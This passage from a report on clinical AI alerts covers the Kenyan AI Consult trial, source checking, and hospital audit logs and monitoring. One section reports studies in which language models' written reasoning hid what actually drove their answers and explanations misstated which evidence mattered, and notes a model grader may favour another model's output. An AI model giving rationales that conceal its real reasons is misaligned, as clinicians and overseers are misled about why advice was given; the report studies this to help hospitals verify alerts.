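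Officers distinguished between good and bad advice to some extent, since they rejected unsafe alerts almost twice as often as safe ones. But they were no less likely to follow an unsafe alert in full. They at least partly followed 60% of unsafe alerts, close to the 58% for harmful advice in the 2024 records, and 78% of safe alerts. The apparent preference for harmful advice in 2024 therefore did not recur. This does not prove that the new design was responsible, because the studies addressed different questions about different kinds of output.

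For every unsafe alert that officers acted on at least in part, they acted on about 28 safe ones. The panel's ratings don't measure how much harm or benefit these alerts caused, so they can't show whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Very few of these involved blind obedience:

- In 487, the officer had followed the advice only partly.
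- In 214, the officer had not followed it at all.
- In 15, the officer had followed it fully.

The 15 match the number of unsafe or neutral alerts that officers followed in full. The panel seems to have treated full compliance as justified when the advice was safe and unjustified otherwise. By that standard, the panel could judge an officer's response unjustified even if she took three of four sensible suggestions. She may have had an unrecorded reason for skipping the fourth, such as the patient being unable to afford it. The 71.6% is therefore good evidence that officers left much safe advice unused, but weaker evidence that they were careless.

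These 1,000 alerts were all red. The review did not cover yellow alerts or visits where the software wrongly showed a green check mark.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

OpenAI gives an example of a useful alert. An officer had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test showed a haemoglobin of 9.9 and unusually small red cells. The alert's rationale included both results and a statement that the diagnosis did not cover the anaemia. The officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the record.

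An alert like this contains several kinds of claim, which need different checks:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The patient's haemoglobin is 9.9 | Look up the laboratory result |
| Anaemia with small red cells can come from a lack of iron | Consult a textbook or guideline |
| The alert is red because the diagnosis leaves out the anaemia | Add anaemia to the diagnosis, run the model again, and see whether the colour changes |

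An officer can do the first check in seconds and may already know the answer to the second. She can't do the third during a visit, and she couldn't tell from the wording if the claim were false. Suppose the model marked nearly every visit involving an antibiotic as red, then wrote whatever medical reason suited the patient. Each rationale might cite real results and be medically sound, but she couldn't detect the pattern from any one of them.

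A model's rationale can influence the colour only if the model writes the rationale first. Even then, other things in the record or the instructions can affect the colour without appearing in the rationale. In one case in the 2024 review, the advice reflected the wording of the developers' instructions and not the patient's needs. Officers couldn't recognize the cause because they don't see those instructions.

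A language model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Neither model was sending clinical alerts, and later models may do better.

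In *Walk the Talk?*, Katie Matton and colleagues (2025) changed one fact at a time, such as a symptom, in medical and other questions to measure how much each fact affected a language model's answer. They then compared these effects with the facts that the model's explanation presented as important. Some explanations misrepresented which evidence had affected the answer. A hospital could run the same test on stored alerts, for instance by taking 200 records whose alerts cited anaemia, removing the anaemia results, and counting how many alerts stayed red.

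An unfaithful rationale, one that doesn't describe what triggered the alert, can still help the patient, for example by pointing to a haemoglobin of 9.9 that the officer had overlooked. But the officer may mistake the rationale for evidence that the software assessed the case properly. It is safer for her to treat it as a list of claims to verify.

### Do the cited sources support the advice?

Some medical tools add references to their answers, which should make the claims easier to verify. Kevin Wu and colleagues tested whether such references support the answers in a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*. Their program, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into separate statements and uses a language model to check each one against the cited pages. Depending on the model that generated them, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30%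 of individual statements lacked support.

An unsupported statement can still be true, as when a model gives the right dose of amoxicillin but links to a page that doesn't mention doses. A doctor who sees the link may assume that somebody has confirmed the dose, so a bad reference can be worse than none. Even a reference that supports the advice doesn't establish that the advice suits the patient, because a guideline on treating pneumonia can't confirm the diagnosis.

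AI Consult puts summaries of Kenyan guidelines into the model's instructions instead of having it search for sources. This probably makes the advice more relevant to the clinics, but it does not guarantee that each recommendation follows from the guidelines. An officer would still have to check the original guideline.

### Checking advice against the record

A hospital can also require every claim about a patient to match an entry in the record. The software might attach the laboratory result to a sentence about haemoglobin and withhold any sentence without a matching entry. This should work well against an invented penicillin allergy.

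A check against the record could catch only some of the errors in the 2024 review. It could catch the 8 responses that conflicted with the record, and might catch some of the 14 misread names and abbreviations if the checking program read them correctly. It would pass the oxygen saturation of 95%, which was in the record. It would not help with the 37 harmful responses that omitted a serious diagnosis, because it examines only what the model wrote.

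The patient's record can also be wrong. Fortune (2025) reports that a healthy British man in his twenties received an appointment letter meant for people with diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them traced it to AI-generated summaries in his notes. A program that checked later advice against those notes would have found support for the false diagnosis.

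Language models also tend to build on false information instead of questioning it. When researchers put made-up medical terms into questions, a single term could produce a detailed answer about something that does not exist, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Adding a one-sentence warning to the instructions cut these errors nearly in half but did not eliminate them.

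Nobody could check thousands of alerts a day by hand, so hospitals would need software. VeriFact, which Philip Chung and colleagues described in 2025, splits a model's text into statements and compares each with the patient's notes. Its verdicts matched clinicians' verdicts up to 93% of the time, more often than the clinicians agreed with one another.

Even an accurate checker would produce many false alarms, because confabulations are uncommon. Suppose it catches 90% of responses with a confabulation and passes 90% of those without one. At the 2024 rate of 3.4%, only 24% of the responses it flags would contain a confabulation. If the software showed each flag to the officer, it would add more alerts, most of them false. If it withheld the flagged advice, officers would lose about a tenth of the sound advice. It could also have the model rewrite each flagged response and then check it again,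 but this would take time.

A language model used to check another model's advice may miss the same errors. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the same kind of records as their physicians. The models' ratings agreed with the physicians' about as well as the physicians' agreed with each other, but they showed larger benefits from AI Consult. Physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 22% fewer in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% fewer in o3's. The models may have been more sensitive to real improvements, or they may have rated records more favorably when another OpenAI model had influenced them. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

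### Newer models and hospital patients

All three studies used versions of GPT-4o, and newer models perform better on written tests. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a Rwandan study in which leading models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Newer models may well confabulate less than 3.4% of the time in live use, but the Kenyan studies can't show how much less, or whether officers would still reject 40% of unsafe alerts if such alerts became rare.

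A better model may be too slow for an alert. Penda considered models that reason at length before answering but prioritized speed, because officers found it awkward to reverse a plan they had already explained to the patient.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) notes that relatively few studies have tested language models with real patient information or in realistic clinics. The Kenyan trial is among the largest, but its patients were very different from those on a hospital ward. Only 1.5% were over 55, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilization or immediate referral, so a patient who triggers a sepsis alert would probably not have been eligible.

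Hospital records are also much longer than clinic records. A visit to a Nairobi clinic may produce a page of notes, while a patient who has spent three weeks in intensive care may have hundreds of pages, including diagnoses that doctors have since ruled out. A longer record gives a model more opportunities to mistake outdated information for current information and makes the mistake harder for a nurse to notice.

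## Do audit logs lead to errors being found and fixed?

Reviewers could count the unsafe red alerts in the Kenyan trial because the software had stored them. Several hospitals have also used their logs to find and fix broken alerts, but none of those described below measured whether fewer patients were harmed as a result.

Monitoring is nonetheless standard advice. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks recommend it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which examined 25 earlier reviews, concluded that much of the literature behind such advice is conceptual and offers little long-term evidence from systems in use.

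### Broken alerts at one hospital

The most detailed cases come from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which wrote its own health record software. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures of rule-based alerts there. They used each alert's normal pattern to estimate how often it should have fired, allowing for weekends and long-term growth.

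| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule kept the old one | 9,774 missing alerts | It failed during a demonstration, over three years later |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days | The team graphed old alert counts |
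| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart disease | A separate drug database stopped listing any drugs of this type | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days | Users complained almost immediately |

An alert can fire several times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was much lower than these figures. Doctors noticed when the upgrade led the software to recommend mammograms for a two-month-old boy, but nobody reported for years that alerts had stopped.

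The log helped to explain the fault in the lead alert but did not shorten it. The hospital had the daily counts all along, and the gap was obvious once somebody graphed them. But nobody did so until 2013, after the amiodarone discovery, and the alert had started working again in 2011.

The team also surveyed 29 doctors in charge of clinical software at US hospitals. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing reports of how their alerts performed. The sample was small and not representative, and the survey is a decade old.

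### Reading the complaints

Logs did lead directly to repairs in a later study at the same hospital group, which by then used Epic's software. A student reviewing overrides happened to notice that some doctors' comments sounded angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then examined the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments. They judged that 62 were broken, meaning that the alert had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic, and that 13 more left out important clinical information. Together, these 75 rules were 27% of all the rules in use.

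One rule meant to warn about low potassium in patients taking digoxin also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged sample) instead of a number. After the hospital corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended beta blockers for patients who already took one, and one doctor wrote, "He is on beta blocker!" This happened because the drug list filed carvedilol under a different heading.

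Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to choose which rules to check first. A random 20 would have included about 12 faulty rules. The 20 whose comments most often contained words or punctuation that suggested irritation included 16, and the 20 with the most comments per alert included only 8. The hospital group now sends the team that maintains the alerts a daily email of all override comments, with the irritated ones highlighted.

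This is the best evidence that someone who reads a log can find and fix errors. One rule produced fewer false alarms, which benefits staff, but the researchers did not measure any effect on patients.

### The surge in sepsis alerts in 2020

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the original Epic sepsis model began to flag many more patients. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the patients whose scores reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, and day 0 is the day of each system's first COVID-19 case.

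| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column came from hospitals cancelling planned surgery, which left fewer and sicker patients. Even if the software had kept sending 953 alerts a day, the share would have risen to 14% by day 21. The rest of the rise came from a 43% increase in the number of alerts.

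The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient because nurses complained, not because anyone had spotted the surge in alerts in a log. A weekly report of the share of patients with an alert might have revealed it one or two weeks earlier, since the share across all the hospitals combined had stayed between 8% and 10% until day 7. A single hospital's figures would have been noisier.

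The counts do not show whether the pause was the right decision, because the researchers did not check how many of the extra alerts were correct. Some may have been, since COVID-19 can cause organ failure. The pause may have spared nurses many useless messages, deprived some patients of useful warnings, or both.

Alerts can also surge when the software has not changed. At the Mayo Clinic, alerts about patients in the wrong kind of isolation rose sharply in April 2023. The hospital's dashboards showed the rise but did not show its cause. According to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, technical staff found no error in the rule, and a panel of more than 30 experts was not familiar with the alert. Interviews with clinical staff pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking around that time.

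### How many hospitals check their models

The best figures come from a national survey that US hospitals answered between April and September 2024. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report on the 71% of hospitals that ran predictive AI within their health records:

| Check | For at least some models | For all or most models |
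|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after the model goes live | 79% | 58% |

These figures are probably too favourable. About half of hospitals did not respond, and the rest described their own practice. Eighteen percent of respondents did not know whether anyone monitored the models after they went live, even though the survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology.

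*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but included hospitals whose models ran outside the health record. It found that 53% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models, and that a third did none of the three checks on most of their models.

Two-thirds of hospitals named a committee for predictive AI as responsible for the results, 60% named department heads, and 41% named information technology staff. Three-quarters named more than one group. Several groups may catch more errors than one, but each may also assume that another is checking. Neither paper reports how often monitoring led a hospital to change or switch off a model.

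*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 70% of hospitals were using AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2025.

### What logs miss

Tuttle and colleagues could count missed cases because they had the revised Epic model's scores for all 31,951 hospitalizations, not just those with an alert. The score never reached the study's threshold in roughly 400 of the 1,049 sepsis cases. A hospital with records of only the alerts could have calculated the positive predictive value of 14.5%, but not the sensitivity of 62%.

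Keeping low scores does not help with rule-based alerts, which have no score. To find out that the lead alert had stopped, the Boston hospital could have run a separate monthly search for two-year-olds without a recent lead test and checked whether each had triggered the alert.

The reasons prescribers record for overriding alerts are often useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that prescribers at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. Of the reasons they typed, 68% were meaningless characters.

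*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. In 650 of 742 overrides, the doctor's stated reason was a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A reviewer would have to search the rest of the record to learn whether the doctor kept the promise.

Wrong alerts that clinicians follow are harder to find than those they dismiss. Suppose a sepsis alert fires for a woman with a viral infection, her doctor orders antibiotics, and she recovers. The log shows an accepted alert, prompt treatment and a good outcome. The Mayo Clinic's review excluded every alert that staff had acted on, and Aaron and colleagues read only the comments of people who had overridden one. Both methods would miss the errors that automation bias causes. Treatment also changes the outcome, so checking the outcome may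 not expose the error either.

The outcome may also be missing from the hospital's records. A patient on amiodarone who never had a thyroid test might develop symptoms a year later and see a doctor elsewhere. To connect her illness with the missing alert, the hospital would need records from other hospitals or insurers.

The log itself can also fail. To find the change that had silenced the lead alert, the Boston team checked a record that staff kept by hand, but it had no entry for that rule since 2006. They then found an automatic log of rule changes, but because of a software fault they couldn't reconstruct the sequence of changes from it. They eventually identified the change by restoring old backup tapes.

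### Detecting rare harm

Suppose a vendor updates an alert, and the update doubles serious harm from 1 to 2 per 1,000 patients. To compare patients before and after the update, the hospital needs this many in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, 0.001 and 0.002. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is about 23,500 patients in each group.

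If the study covers only patients with an alert, Michigan's hospital would need about three years of data on them after the update. By then, about 47 patients would have suffered serious harm instead of 23 or 24. A small hospital where 500 patients a year have an alert would need 47 years.

A hospital that already knew the old rate precisely would need only about 12,000 patients after the update. But a small hospital can't know a rate of 1 per 1,000 precisely from its own records, because it would see one case every two years.

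### Pooling data between hospitals

Forty hospitals with 500 such patients a year could together collect 23,500 in about 14 months. They would not have to share patients' records, since each could send totals for every version of the alert. But the totals would be comparable only if the hospitals:

- recorded the model version and threshold behind every alert;
- used the same definition of serious harm and looked for it equally hard;
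- counted all the patients the alert was meant to cover, including those on whom it did not fire;
- allowed analysts to compare patients within each hospital, so that a change in which hospitals contributed most patients could not look like a change in the software.

The analysis also needs funding and vendor contracts that permit it. Such arrangements are rare. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches* found little national or regional coordination of evaluation. One exception is Catalonia, which offers evaluation as a service to teams introducing AI, though its structures are still at an early stage. In the US survey, small and independent hospitals were less likely than others to evaluate their models, although they would gain most from pooling.

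Pooling totals can hide a fault at a single hospital. If harm at one of the 40 rose from 1 to 10 per 1,000, the combined rate would rise only to about 1.2. Pooled data are therefore best for finding faults in a model that all the hospitals share, and each hospital still has to monitor its own data feeds and settings.

Hospitals can also pool descriptions of faults, which requires no statistics. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found that similar faults recurred at different organizations and in different record systems. For example, Aaron and colleagues found an alert that called for blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases from various organizations in which the software mishandled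 how patients took a drug. Staff at a small hospital who read about such a case can check their own alert rules the same day.

### Three ways to review a log

Hospitals can review a random sample of entries, investigate only the incidents that staff report, or have software watch for drift.

| Method | Most likely to find | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Common errors, including wrong alerts that clinicians followed | Rare serious harm |
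| Reported incidents | Floods of alerts and obvious harm | Missing alerts and errors that nobody recognized |
| Automatic drift detection | Sudden changes in inputs, scores or alert counts | Faults present from the start and slow declines |

Only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the software is wrong. But if 2 in every 1,000 entries involve serious harm, a reviewer would have to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At ten minutes each, this would take 250 hours. The sample should include patients without alerts. Reviewers can find more cases the software missed by sampling heavily from patients who later had the condition.

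Incident reports take little effort to collect and often explain the fault, as the angry comments did. They can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. A rise in reports may mean that the software has become worse or that staff have become more willing to complain.

Drift detection is the fastest method because it can be done before outcomes are known. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking coding practices, the mix of patients, alert volume and overrides, as well as the inputs. The simplest version compares the number of alerts each day with the number expected. The Boston lead alert should have fired about 208 times a day, so a day with none would have been clearly abnormal. At a clinic that averages two alerts a day, chance alone would produce a day without alerts about 14% of the time,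 but three in a row only about 0.2% of the time.

Slow changes are harder to detect. The amiodarone alert kept working for patients who already had the old drug code, and it was designed not to fire in a patient's first year on the drug. The number of alerts therefore didn't change for a year and then fell gradually. Software that compared each week's count with the previous week's would probably have missed this. Comparing each month's count with the number of patients on the drug would have worked better. No comparison over time can find a rule that was wrong from its first day, which is why Aaron and colleagues recommend combining methods.

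A small hospital could reasonably start with automatic counts and read override comments daily, then also review a modest random sample of accepted alerts and missed cases. It would still need other hospitals' data to learn about rare harm.

### Do logs shift blame to clinicians?

A log may show that a named doctor dismissed a correct alert at 02:59, but it is less likely to show that she had seen 30 false alarms that night, or that two patients needed her at once, unless someone looks for this. Critics therefore fear that logs mainly give hospitals and vendors evidence against clinicians. This could worsen the fear of liability that already discourages overrides, and doctors might write their override reasons to protect themselves rather than to inform others.

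A doctor may be worse off without a log. The patient's chart already records what the doctor did, but often not what the software told her. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* distinguishes mistakes caused by a badly designed display from errors in the software itself. A lawyer or reviewer needs a record of the inputs and the text on the screen to tell either of these from carelessness. If a patient on amiodarone had developed thyroid disease in 2012, the alert log could have helped show that the doctor never received the reminder she relied on.

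Logs can also be used as evidence against the hospital. A graph showing that an alert had been silent for 850 days is evidence that managers should have noticed. This risk might encourage a hospital to repair its alerts, but also to keep fewer logs or avoid reading them. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects some safety analyses from use in lawsuits, but not original patient records, so hospitals can't promise clinicians that a log will stay out of court.

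The objection is therefore a much better reason to control how hospitals use logs than to stop keeping them. A hospital could hide clinicians' names from routine reviewers, record how many alerts each clinician had received that shift, and keep the reviews separate from discipline. Clinicians would have more reason to write honest comments if they saw the hospital remove broken alerts in response.

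### A trial of auditing

To test cheaply whether audits fix faults, a hospital could log all its alerts but have a team review only a random half each month, with authority to correct what it found. Staff could still report problems with any alert. After a year, analysts who did not know which alerts the team had reviewed would check them all. If 27% of the unreviewed alerts were faulty, as in the study by Aaron and colleagues, and auditing cut this to 13%, about 250 alerts would be enough to detect the difference, and one large hospital has that many. The trial might understate the benefit, because correcting a shared drug list would repair alerts in both halves.

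Showing that audits reduce harm would take a much larger trial that randomizes whole hospitals. Every hospital would keep the same full log. Half would get a funded team to read it and fix faults, while the rest would store it and respond to complaints as usual. This would separate the effect of reading the log from the effect of having one.

The researchers would search every hospital's records for the same warning signs of harm, such as late antibiotics or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Reviewers who did not know which hospitals had teams would then judge whether a wrong or missing alert had contributed to the harm. The researchers could not rely on the teams' own findings to count harm, because hospitals that search more thoroughly will find more of it.

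If audits cut serious harm from 2 to 1 per 1,000 patients, the trial would need 23,500 patients in each group to detect the change, before allowing for similarities between patients in the same hospital. With 2,000 patients per hospital and an intracluster correlation of 0.001, the number triples to about 70,500, or roughly 35 hospitals in each group. The researchers should also record how long each fault lasted. If the teams fixed faults sooner but harm did not fall, they were probably not finding the faults that hurt patients.
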